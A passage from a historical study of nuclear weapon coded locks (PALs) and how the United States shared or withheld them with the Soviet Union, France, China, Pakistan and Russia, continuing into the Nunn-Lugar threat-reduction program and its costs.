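In 1974, during an armed conflict between two countries (presumably Greece and Turkey, over Cyprus), the US secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no PALs and that some commanders in both countries wanted those weapons. Installing the remaining PALs took two more years, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

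The US Navy mostly went without PALs. Its ships carried no foreign crews, their weapons were hard to steal, and sending a code to a submerged submarine was difficult. Instead, a launch required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

### From a switch to part of the warhead

The American locks fall into lettered categories. The table follows Columbia University's history, which compiles them from published sources that do not always agree.

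| Category | Code | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A | Four digits (five in some sources) | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| B | Four digits | A similar switch for bombs; aircrews could operate it from the cockpit, and technicians could relock the weapon or change its code |
| C | Six digits | Disabled the bomb after too many wrong codes; possibly just a later version of B |
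| D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, so that one message could unlock a whole group of weapons; other codes served for training or for disabling the weapon |
| F | Twelve digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A thief who needed ten seconds for each attempt could try them all in about 28 hours, and on average would succeed in half that time. But if the weapon disables itself after *n* wrong attempts, the chance of guessing a *d*-digit code is *n*/10^*d*. If *n* is ten, the chance is one in 100,000 for a six-digit code and one in 100 billion for a twelve-digit code.

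A capable thief would not bother to guess the code, however. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver explain in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that a thief can pick a lock or bypass it, as a car thief does by hot-wiring the ignition. The earliest PALs were attached to a weapon's electrical circuits. Designers realized that someone could wire around them fairly easily, so they buried the lock deep inside the weapon.

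Burying the lock only delayed an intruder who had tools and time. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory began working on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone tampered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and engineers built this feature into weapons with Category D and F locks. Trying to bypass the lock, or entering too many wrong codes, leaves such a weapon useless until the factory rebuilds it. This came close to the fourth objective on Wiesner's list.

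Stein and Feaver reported the belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. No outsider can check that claim. In 1976, the American admiral Gerald Miller told Congress more modestly that the locks were there to reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation.

The earliest kind of lock was a switch in the arming circuit that could be closed only with a numerical code held elsewhere. An engineer could learn the idea from that one sentence without learning anything about the warhead's shape, explosives or nuclear material. He would have to find a suitable place for the switch in his own weapon, but he would know that weapon far better than any foreigner.

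The later kind of link cannot be separated from the warhead in this way. To make a weapon disable itself, its designers have to know which parts are essential, how someone might try to reach them, and how to wreck them without causing a nuclear explosion. These details differ from one weapon to the next. A foreign adviser would need to see the recipient's design or explain his own, and much of the skill is tacit knowledge that engineers pass on by working together.

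The details of the later locks are secret, so how closely they depend on warhead design remains partly a guess. Columbia University's history finds no positive evidence that a PAL would reveal how the bomb works, but it treats the protective skin around the weapon as more sensitive than the lock. It suggests that the details of the lock are also kept secret because they would be most useful to a terrorist group or non-nuclear state that had obtained an American bomb.

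The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes permissive action links as supplements to the administrative controls on nuclear weapons. People still have to choose, store and change the codes, and decide who may know them.

### Did the Air Force set the code to zero?

The best-known story about American launch codes concerns a different device, a coded control in the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles, which stand in silos in the United States. The device controlled the launch of the missile and was separate from any lock inside the warhead. The Kennedy administration took up a "permissive link for Minuteman" in August 1963, according to the catalogue of The President and the Bomb.

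Bruce Blair, the specialist on Soviet nuclear command, was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, recounted a conversation with Robert McNamara, who had considered the locks essential as secretary of defense and was sure they had worked as he intended. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it.

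The military denied this after the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, replying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) responded with more detail, writing that until 1977 crews had to set a panel in the launch center to eight zeros before they turned their keys, or the missiles would not accept the command.

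Blair had done the job himself and described a particular panel and procedure. The Air Force had the records but also had a reason to deny an embarrassing story. No document made public so far settles the matter. Columbia University's history gives the zeros as fact but offers no separate proof.

If Blair was right, the president believed for years in a safeguard that was installed but didn't work. Even a good lock gives no negative control if everyone knows the code. A foreign government would have had even less chance than McNamara of discovering the problem.

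### How Moscow heard about the locks

Stein and Feaver, the political scientist Dan Caldwell in his 1987 article "Permissive Action Links", and Ding in 2024 have studied American help with permissive action links. The early Soviet case consists of four episodes.

The first was publicity. Reporters wrote about the new locks with help from the Pentagon. Some publicity was unavoidable because Kennedy had to ask Congress for extra money to carry out his order. A Soviet diplomat in Washington could have learned about the locks by reading newspapers. It is harder to show that the Pentagon meant a particular article for Soviet readers, since the same article would also have reassured Americans and Europeans.

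In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about the locks at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He publicly confirmed that they existed and explained why a country might want them. This is the best-documented step because the speech later appeared in print. The speech was about restraint in American military decisions, and the locks were a good example because the United States had adopted them without waiting for a treaty.

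American officials also briefed academics, who raised the subject in 1963 at one of the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. The Soviet participants needed official approval to attend, and some could report what they heard to senior people at home. The Americans came as private individuals, so neither government had to take a position. The subject also came up in 1963 at a meeting with Soviet officials in Chicago.

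Historians rely mainly on what participants later said about the briefings and the two meetings. Such memories are usually more reliable about whether a conversation took place than about exactly what anyone said, and people who took part in a hopeful initiative may overstate its effect. Kennedy's order of June 1962 cannot confirm these accounts, because it deals entirely with fitting locks to American weapons and contains nothing about telling the Soviet Union.

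Thomas Schelling, who had argued in 1961 that enemies could gain from cooperating on arms, remarked on how easily people grasped the concept of a permissive action link. His remark fits what the United States could offer in 1962 and 1963. The simple switch was just going into production, and Livermore had not yet shown that a weapon could reliably resist tampering. American officials therefore had only a crude lock to share and did not have to choose between it and an advanced one.

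### Should an enemy know?

The United States told the Soviet Union out of self-interest, as with the hotline. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had also asked about nuclear proliferation in the Soviet bloc, and locked weapons would be safer if the Soviet Union ever stationed them with its allies. Sharing the idea had almost no drawbacks and did not weaken American deterrence.

Telling the Soviet Union about the locks also carried a risk. If Soviet planners knew that American weapons in Europe needed a code from headquarters, they would have had one more reason to attack the headquarters. The risk was limited, since command posts were already obvious targets and explaining the principle of the lock did not reveal the codes or who held them.

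The locks were a more delicate subject within NATO, because saying more about them drew attention to how loosely the United States had guarded its weapons before and to its doubts about allied pilots. Kennedy's instruction to consult the secretary of state shows that he expected some kind of political trouble, though the instruction concerned the schedule for installing the locks.

Secrecy law limited what officials could say to anyone. The White House had marked Wiesner's memorandum secret and also restricted, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons. An official could say that a coded switch existed but could not hand over a wiring diagram. The readiness effect was another reason for caution. If locks had made American officers more willing to disperse their weapons in a crisis, locks might have the same effect on Soviet officers.

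These objections apply much more strongly to giving away a design than to mentioning an idea. The administration conveyed the idea through newspaper articles and talks among scientists, which needed no treaty or Senate vote. These methods also spared Soviet officials from admitting that their weapons lacked something.

Sharing only the principle also required less trust. Soviet generals would have had good reason to fear that a lock from an American factory contained a hidden way to disable their missiles. A lock that Soviet engineers had designed and built, with codes that only the Soviets knew, carried no such risk. The hotline's designers had solved a similar problem by using a cipher machine that anyone could buy.

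### Did Soviet locks come from American hints?

The Soviet Union had locks by the end of the Cold War. In September 1991, a month after the failed coup, Blair and a second specialist, Pavlov, said that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that opened only with codes from the leadership (Los Angeles Times, 1991). That went further than American practice, since American missile submarines had no comparable lock at the time.

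It is much less clear when the Soviet locks first appeared. Kramer dates them to the second half of the 1960s, which is hard to reconcile with the 2004 memoir of Thomas Reed, a former US secretary of the air force. According to Columbia University's summary of the memoir, American officials first approached Moscow about PALs in 1971, and the Soviets were not interested. Reed wrote that the Soviets had no PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people".

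If Reed was right about everything, the disclosures of 1961 to 1963 had produced nothing after eight years. But he did not join the Pentagon until 1973, so his account of this is secondhand. General Gribkov, who planned the Soviet deployment to Cuba, implied that the Soviet Union had its own technical controls at some point.

Kramer and Reed may disagree partly over what counts as a PAL. To an American, a PAL was a lock inside the warhead, so a Soviet official could have said truthfully that his country had none, even though its missiles could not leave their silos without a code from Moscow. This is only a guess, but it would make both accounts partly right. An approach in 1971 also does not rule out quieter hints in 1963 that Reed may not have known about.

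The case for American influence rests mostly on timing. American officials talked about coded locks in 1962 and 1963, and by Kramer's dates the Soviet Union began installing them a few years later. That is about how long engineers who had heard of the idea would have needed to develop, test and produce a device.

But the Soviet Union would have needed something like a lock in those years anyway, because it had begun handing armed missiles to silo crews. A country that had put a man into orbit in 1961 could also have invented a code-operated switch without much difficulty.

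Soviet engineers also developed safeguards that the United States did not use. Blair and Pavlov reported that Soviet operational missiles carried explosive charges that could destroy them if they were launched by accident or strayed off course, while American missiles carried such charges only on test flights. Soviet designers were evidently working on the problem of unwanted launches independently.

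The published accounts include no Soviet document from the 1960s that cites the American locks as a reason to build one, and no engineer who remembered hearing of them from a colleague back from Pugwash. Either would be better proof of American influence. The surest conclusion is that Soviet officials could easily have learned the idea by the end of 1963, when McNaughton's speech had been public for a year.

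The hints may have mattered even if Soviet engineers had already thought of a lock. A Soviet official who favored locks could tell skeptical generals that the Americans, who worried just as much about a surprise attack, had accepted locks. No record shows that anyone made this argument.

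## Why did Russia get more help with warhead security than China or Pakistan?

The coded lock, or PAL, that the Soviet Union heard about in the early 1960s was simple enough to explain in a speech, but later American PALs were too closely tied to warhead design to explain so openly. Since then the United States has had to decide how much to help France, China, Pakistan and Russia. It gave French scientists hints about their own designs and worked jointly with Russian laboratories for more than a decade. It helped China and Pakistan with guarding sites and nuclear material, but did not give them PALs.

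### France and negative guidance

France tested its first bomb in 1960, and in 1966 President de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command. President Nixon wanted better relations and was willing to help the French nuclear force in secret. The political scientist Richard Ullman described this help in a 1989 article, "The Covert French Connection", which relied largely on unnamed officials.

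American law barred officials from giving France weapon designs, so the two countries used a method called negative guidance. French scientists described their plans, and American scientists told them whether they were on the right track. The subjects reportedly included coded locks.

Suppose a French engineer proposed putting a lock at a certain point in the firing circuit. An American who knew that a thief could wire around a lock there could tell him to look elsewhere, without drawing anything or mentioning an American weapon. A perfectly chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 of them could single out one design among about a million. Real questions are much less efficient, but a few answers can still save years of testing. It is debatable whether the method obeyed the law or only got around it.

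Negative guidance works only if the recipient shows its own designs to the adviser. France could do this with an ally, but a rival would have been revealing its weapon designs to the United States. The method also works for any part of a weapon. By Ullman's account, American scientists also helped France build smaller warheads and better missiles, which made the French force more capable as well as safer. Henry Kissinger, who discussed the help with the French defense minister in 1973, also hoped to use it to influence French policy.

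### China's request for locks

Most accounts place China's request for PALs in the early 1990s, after the Tiananmen Square crisis of 1989 had raised doubts about the army's loyalty. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) puts it about a decade earlier. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, bases this on an interview with Harold Agnew, the physicist who had told the young sentry to shoot the bomb and who later ran Los Alamos.

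In 1982 Agnew visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very shortsighted. If he remembered the visit correctly, China wanted the locks before Tiananmen, although Tiananmen may have been a reason to ask again.

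Contacts between the two countries' weapons scientists grew over the next decade. In June 1988 a Chinese group that included Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos. In 1990 five Americans, three of whom worked in foreign intelligence, went to Lop Nur. Hecker and his colleagues reviewed these contacts in a May 1994 paper for the Department of Energy and raised concerns about Chinese warheads. The designs apparently lacked one-point safety, so a warhead could produce a significant nuclear explosion if its ordinary explosive went off at a single point. China also seemed to rely on careful handling rather than on explosives that resist fire and shock. They suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

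That October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the main site of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. He then recommended joint work in four areas, including the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised the laboratories' contacts. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

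The program's main achievement was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. American and Chinese specialists showed officials how to combine equipment for protecting nuclear material with a system for tracking it. Both sides hoped to build up to more sensitive subjects, but they ran out of time.

In January 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox concluded in a classified report that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The press reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained American secrets by espionage, but thought it had probably used them to inform its own designs rather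 than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess how laboratory contacts could help with safety and with command and control. Hardly anyone in Washington pursued this, and China cut off contact with the laboratories.

Attempts to resume cooperation in 2003 failed over the wording of a letter. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research, wanted Washington to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency and favored resuming the work, found that officials would agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The wording mattered in China because much of the public had believed the Cox report, and the country's weapons pioneers felt that their relatives now saw them as thieves.

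Cooperation with Chinese civilian institutes did resume. American specialists helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a jointly planned training center opened near Beijing in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that university researchers held with Chinese weapons experts from 2014 to 2020. The training center hosted unofficial talks on nuclear security in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers. Rivalry between the two governments has derailed official talks.

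### Pakistan and the hidden switch

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or sympathetic insiders could get hold of a Pakistani weapon. David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan secure its weapons. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detectors for nuclear material and training for Pakistani guards.

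The Bush administration also debated whether to offer PALs and decided against it, partly on legal grounds. Pakistani officers were unwilling to accept them because they suspected that an American lock would contain a secret "kill switch" that the United States could use to disable the weapon.

The suspicion that an American lock contained a hidden off switch would have been hard to disprove. A Pakistani engineer could test the lock for months and find nothing, because a hidden function may respond only to a signal the tester does not know. American secrecy law was an obstacle to sharing full drawings, and the drawings would not have proved that the delivered device matched them. Pakistan's fear was also reasonable, because an American president might well have wanted to turn off Pakistan's weapons in a crisis with India or after a coup in Islamabad.

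A fence or a helicopter carries much less of this risk because it never touches the warhead. Pakistan still would not let Americans visit its most sensitive sites, so Washington could not fully check how its equipment was helping. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organization that guards the arsenal, said Pakistan had developed its own coded locks, but outsiders cannot confirm how well they work.

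### Russia and the joint projects

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked closely together in 1988, three years before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured the force of an underground nuclear explosion set off by the other. The visitors buried a cable near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it.

The Soviet side worried that the cable would also pick up electrical signals revealing how the bomb worked. At first, its scientists could not explain why without giving away the secret. The two teams then agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. Evgeny Avrorin, who led the scientific work at one of the two Soviet weapons institutes, recalled the episode in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*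 (2023), and considered trust the experiment's most important result.

In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a separate meeting about taking warheads apart. Rady Ilkaev, a senior Russian scientist, named several topics and warned that such sensitive work would need careful handling. He later explained that the Chernobyl disaster had convinced most Russian weapons specialists that safety had to depend on technology as well as rules, and that the Americans were ahead in the technology.

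Washington was slow to respond. In the meantime Sandia, the American laboratory that had built the first PALs, set aside $1 million of its own weapons budget for work with the Russians, and the State Department approved joint seminars. The first meeting took place in Ekaterinburg in July 1993. By the end of September the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in all. Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only two more short rounds. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement in December 1994.

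Specialists then met for workshops on topics including lightning, fires, disloyal insiders and emergency response. At a workshop in Sarov in June 2000, scientists from the Livermore laboratory explained how they used a solvent to remove explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift".

In the largest joint project, Russian institutes and companies designed an electronic system, AMIS, that monitored the condition of a warhead inside its container. Sandia had developed a similar system, and each side tested the other's and found that it worked. A follow-up project, TOBOS (from the Russian for "technologies for the safety of hazardous systems"), moved AMIS from the laboratory to Russian military test sites near Saint Petersburg, where engineers tried it in storage, on trucks and on trains. The 12th Main Directorate, which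 holds Russia's warheads, took part, and the Russian military later used some of the technology.

AMIS avoided Pakistan's problem because the Russians designed it themselves. They could examine Sandia's version without installing it on a weapon. The Americans also gained. According to Afanasiev's *Summary of RFNC-VNIIEF Joint Nuclear Safety Projects*, the Pentagon paid the Sarov institute to write a book on the safety of Russian nuclear weapons.

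The United States did not give Russia American locks, and Russia did not obviously need them, since its long-range missiles already had codes by 1991. American officials also refused to supply the fast computers that the Russians believed the energy secretary had promised. By 2003, both the money for the joint work and the list of permitted subjects were shrinking. The two governments disagreed about who would pay if something went wrong, and Russia wanted a more formal agreement. The exchange had wound down by 2007.

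### Five objections to sharing

Commanders tend to keep a safer or better-locked weapon on higher alert or to use it more widely. This readiness effect helped win the Joint Chiefs of Staff over to PALs in the 1960s. China and Pakistan are thought to have stored most of their warheads apart from their missiles for many years, which is a strong form of negative control. A general with good locks could argue that separate storage was no longer necessary, which might make the arsenal more dangerous.

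But governments raise alert levels mainly because they fear losing their weapons in a first strike. If they are going to put missiles on alert anyway, it is better that the missiles have locks. China is some evidence that governments will raise alert levels without locks, because it received no American PALs and the US Department of Defense believes it has put part of its force on higher alert. The objection is strongest when the recipient has no plans to stop storing warheads separately from missiles, since it might change its plans once it has locks.

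Helping Pakistan also risked looking like approval of its bomb. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American sanctions, and other governments might have concluded that the United States would punish a country for building a bomb and then pay to secure it. This worry seems exaggerated, because no government would take on the cost of a nuclear program to get warhead locks, and the United States did give Pakistan a great deal of other equipment to secure its weapons. The administration limited the political damage by keeping the aid secret.

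The legal objection rests on the Nonproliferation Treaty. Article I forbids nuclear states to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and to help non-nuclear states make or acquire them. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear state only if it tested a weapon before 1967. China tested one in 1964, so only the first ban applies to it, and a lock is neither a weapon nor control over one. The refusal that Agnew heard in the 1980s therefore had a weak legal basis. The treaty is a greater obstacle to helping Pakistan, which counts as a non-nuclear state despite its tests, though a lawyer could still argue that a lock does not help anyone make a bomb.

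The American Atomic Energy Act is stricter because it forbids officials to share restricted information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless a special agreement allows it. A modern PAL is part of the weapon's design, so describing one in detail would almost certainly break the law. But Congress can change the law, as it did in 1994 when it allowed presidents to share some restricted information with other countries to help control and account for weapons and nuclear material.

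Explaining how American warhead locks work could help a rival look for a way to open a stolen weapon, or to block the codes on weapons that the United States needed to fire. American officials can reduce this risk by sharing only the principle behind the locks, or by helping the recipient design something different from what American forces use. The Russian monitoring system shows that the second approach can work, although a monitor on a container reveals much less than a lock inside a warhead.

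Domestic politics is the hardest objection to answer, because a good argument may not help. Sharing works by preventing accidents, and politicians cannot point to an accident that did not happen. If the recipient later turns out to have stolen secrets, everyone who approved the program has to explain their decision. The Nixon administration dealt with this problem by keeping its help to France secret. The laboratories working with China could not rely on secrecy once the Cox committee began asking questions.

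### Ding's explanation

In a 2024 study, Ding explains why the United States shared some safeguards with rivals and withheld others partly by tacit knowledge, which engineers cannot put into documents. A simple safeguard requires little of it, so one government can pass the idea on through a speech or a newspaper. A complex safeguard requires long contact between specialists who know secrets, and neither government will permit that unless it trusts the other not to exploit it. Ding argues that such trust comes from earlier technical cooperation, like the 1988 measurements. He compares cases and draws on 20 interviews, which help show what the people involved were thinking when the documents remain closed.

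The table sorts the American cases by how complex the safeguard was and how much technical contact came before it.

| Case | Safeguard at issue | Earlier technical contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The principle of a coded switch | Very little | Shared through speeches and scientific meetings |
| France, 1970s | Advice on French designs | Some, as an ally | Negative guidance |
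| China, 1990–99 | PALs and warhead safety | Visits, but no joint weapons work | Protection of nuclear material only |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | PALs | Almost none | About $100 million of basic equipment |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead monitoring and safe dismantlement | Joint measurements in 1988, workshops in 1993 | Long joint projects |

At a meeting in London in 1995, an American asked Ryabev, a Russian deputy minister, what worried him most about maintaining the Russian arsenal without nuclear tests. He answered, "People." Weapons change in small ways as they age, and he feared that specialists who had never designed or tested one would lack the tacit knowledge to recognize which changes mattered.

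Participants in the work with Russia also describe trust as Ding's theory predicts. Paul White of Los Alamos said in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable that trust grew out of repeated meetings and made the later programs possible. The speed of the 1994 negotiations also fits the theory, because the scientists had already agreed among themselves on most of what they wanted to do.

A lack of tacit knowledge does not explain why the Russians had not learned earlier of the solvent that impressed them in 2000, since an American could have named it in a letter. More likely, neither side had felt able to discuss stuck explosive, because doing so would have meant admitting to a problem inside its own warheads. Trust may therefore matter for simple help too, when the recipient has to reveal a weakness before anyone can offer a remedy.

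As the theory implies, a long exchange between specialists can't be limited to safety, because the habits that help engineers secure weapons also help them build weapons. According to Hecker, Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked their computer models. China later rebuilt its own weapons academy along similar lines. Hecker still thinks the contacts were worth having, because they improved Chinese nuclear security and gave Americans a rare view of a closed program.

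### Was it really trust?

The comparison covers only four countries, and they differ in many ways besides trust. France was an ally, Russia's state had just collapsed, China was accused of spying, and Pakistan had built its bomb outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. With so few cases, several explanations can fit all four equally well, so the sequence of events within each case is more useful for choosing between them.

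The Soviet collapse is the most obvious rival explanation. It left Russian weapons scientists short of money and gave Washington an urgent reason to worry about Russia's warheads. Yuri Barmakov, who directed one of the Russian institutes, admitted that his side was first motivated by curiosity and "materialistic interest". A colleague at another institute denied that money was the main motive, but this is weak evidence because few scientists would say that it was. China had no comparable crisis; Hecker expected to find one in its weapons complex in 1994 but did not.

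Pakistan's case suggests that urgency was not enough. After 2001, American officials worried at least as much about Pakistani weapons as they had about Russian ones, and they were willing to pay, yet the two governments never began joint work on the warheads. Russian and American scientists already had some experience of each other from the 1988 measurements when the Soviet Union collapsed and the money arrived. The collapse probably explains why both governments wanted to cooperate, and the earlier contact helps explain why their scientists could do it so quickly.

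The French and Chinese cases weaken the idea that law decided the outcome. In the early 1980s, both countries counted as nuclear-weapon states under the Nonproliferation Treaty, and neither had joined it. Yet the United States had already helped France and would not help China.

Political risk explains the Chinese case at least as well as a lack of trust does. By late 1994 the American and Chinese scientists got on well and wanted to discuss weapons safety. Du Xiangwan, a vice president of the Chinese academy, had told Hecker that spring that they were writing a paper together and had just finished the introduction. Officials in Washington then narrowed the program, four years before the Cox committee existed. Ding can claim this as support for the trust explanation, because fear of spying is a form of distrust. But the distrust came from the officials, and more contact between scientists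 did not change their minds.

The failed letter of 2003 to 2006 is clearer evidence of a political cause. Relations between the two governments were good, and Brooks and his Chinese counterparts wanted to resume cooperation. They could not because no one in Washington would sign a letter contradicting the Cox report. This account comes from Hecker, who had promoted the program and had reason to blame politicians for its failure, but the Chinese demand for the two conditions is specific and hard to explain otherwise.

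The American laboratories also had more freedom with Russia at the start. David Nokes, who ran Sandia's Russian program, recalled that many officials still saw Russia as the enemy in 1992 and 1993. Sandia went ahead with its own money because nobody was willing to say no. Six government bodies supervised the Chinese program almost from the beginning, so its scientists never had the chance to show results before the objections began.

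China's dealings with Russia also cast doubt on how much trust has to come first. The two countries had broken off nuclear cooperation around 1960, and China moved some of its weapons laboratories into remote hills for fear of Soviet bombing. Yet in May 1993 Russian weapons scientists traveled to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind useful in developing warheads. The work was more sensitive than anything Washington allowed its own laboratories to do there, and it began within 18 months of the Soviet collapse. Personal ties from the 1950s may have helped, but the two governments gave permission before their scientists had much recent experience of working together.

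## What did Nunn-Lugar pay for, and what did it achieve?

The Nunn-Lugar program was an effort to secure and destroy Soviet weapons after the failed coup of August 1991 and the Soviet collapse that followed. By the time American and Russian weapons laboratories began their joint projects in 1993, with a budget of half a million dollars, Congress had already authorized the Defense Department to spend up to $800 million on Nunn-Lugar.

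When the Soviet Union broke up, it had more than 11,000 nuclear warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). Thousands of shorter-range weapons were in depots. Nobody knew which governments would end up with the weapons, or whether the soldiers guarding them would still be paid. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar warned that someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon. Nunn told the Senate that the world was about to see either its greatest destruction of nuclear weapons or its greatest spread of them.

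### A reluctant Congress

Congress noted in *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) that Gorbachev had asked for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons. Many members still did not want to send money to an old enemy during a recession, with an election a year away. Earlier that autumn, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had proposed taking $1 billion from the defense budget for aid to the Soviet Union, but had to drop it for lack of support.

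Nunn, a Democrat, and Lugar, a Republican, then proposed a smaller sum for weapons alone. They invited senators from both parties to hear Ash Carter of Harvard, who had just finished a study of what could go wrong with the Soviet arsenal. On November 25 the Senate approved their amendment by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law on December 12.

The senators designed the law with doubters in mind. It required no new money, but the president could transfer up to $400 million from the fiscal 1992 defense budget, according to the text reprinted in the National Academies' *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006). The program was also to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible, so much of the money would go to American companies. The matching appropriation, which FAS reproduces, included a proviso about the readiness of American forces.

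The money was harder to spend than to get. In July 1992, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects, but Congress still doubled the limit.

### From certification to audit

Before a country could receive help, the president had to certify each year that the country was committed to six things. It would spend substantial resources of its own on dismantling weapons it was obliged to destroy. It would forgo military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs, and would not replace the weapons it destroyed. It would not put material from old warheads into new ones, and it would let the United States verify the destruction. In the 1993 version of the list reproduced by FAS, the last two commitments were to comply with arms control agreements and to respect human rights.

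A president could certify a country's commitment without proving that the country had fulfilled it, but the certification requirement still caused delays. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration would not certify Russia because of doubts about its chemical and biological weapons, and new work stopped until Congress allowed a waiver.

The United States and Russia also needed an umbrella agreement, which set the legal terms for all projects in a country. They signed it on June 17, 1992. It exempted American aid from Russian taxes and protected the United States and its contractors from liability. If a crane operator dropped a missile and the spilled fuel killed someone, Russia could not make the American company pay. Few companies would have accepted work on old missiles without that protection.

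Implementing agreements under the umbrella agreement covered particular kinds of work, such as destroying missiles or moving warheads. They listed the types and amounts of help, and the governments usually amended them every year to add money. A delay in signing an amendment could hold up a project for months.

The Defense Department then bought goods and services. In the first years it mostly sent equipment, including cranes, cutting tools, vehicles and armored blankets to shield warheads on trains. Later it hired American firms to manage whole projects, often with Russian subcontractors. Russian agencies therefore received equipment or finished buildings, and little cash that officials could divert.

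American inspectors could check how recipients used the equipment, but the rules favored the host. For missile-destruction aid in Russia, inspectors had to give 30 days' written notice of an audit and could carry out at most three audits a year, at no more than two sites at a time (Steensma, 2003, *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the Defense Department's inspector general).

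### Securing a warhead store

The work on Russian warhead storage sites shows how long these steps could take. Congress first funded it in fiscal 1995. Russia was reluctant to say how many sites needed better protection and would not let Americans visit them to plan the work. The Defense Department therefore supplied perimeter fencing as a quick fix.

Russia also took more than 18 months to sign an implementing agreement for warhead transport and security, because it did not want to reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). Further agreements in February 2003 gave American specialists some access to design alarms and other equipment for particular sites. They worked on storage sites for weapons taken out of deployment and stayed away from sites where Russian forces kept weapons ready for use.

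In February 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up security work at Russia's warhead stores. Russia identified all the remaining stores that needed work, and the United States agreed to equip 15 of them, eight through the Defense Department and seven through the Energy Department. By the end of 2008 the two departments had installed alarms and systems for keeping track of warheads. The Defense Department also set up a center where Russians learned to use and maintain the equipment, then helped with upkeep until June 2013, when the Russian Defense Ministry took over.

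The process took about 18 years, including nearly eight to get access to the stores. The stores were most vulnerable in the 1990s, when Russia's guards were poorest. By the time most of the alarms were working, Russia had enough oil revenue to buy its own.

### Results and costs

By the Defense Department's own count, the program had helped deactivate 7,616 warheads and destroy 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines as of January 31, 2014. A deactivated warhead is no longer deployed, but it has not necessarily been dismantled. The missile figure includes weapons carried by aircraft as well as long-range missiles.

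The Energy Department also improved security at 39 Russian Navy warhead storage sites, 25 sites on 11 missile bases and nine sites of the 12th Main Directorate. The navy's sites held about 4,000 warheads. These numbers can't simply be added to the 15 stores in the 2005 agreement, because the agencies counted sites differently and the lists overlap.

The table shows where much of the money went, using figures from the Congressional Research Service.

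| Purpose | Fiscal years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, silos, submarines and bombers in Russia | 1993–2014 | $1,774 million |
| The same in Ukraine | 1993–2015 | $594 million |
| The same in Kazakhstan | 1994–1996 | $65 million |
| The same in Belarus | 1994–1996 | $3 million |
| Secure transport of warheads | 1995–2011 | $355 million |
| Security at warhead stores (Defense Department) | 1995–2011 | About $840 million |
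| Security at Russian Navy sites (Energy Department) | 2002–2012 | $368 million |
| Security at missile-force sites (Energy Department) | 2002–2012 | $675 million |
| Destroying Russian chemical weapons | To 2014 | About $1 billion |

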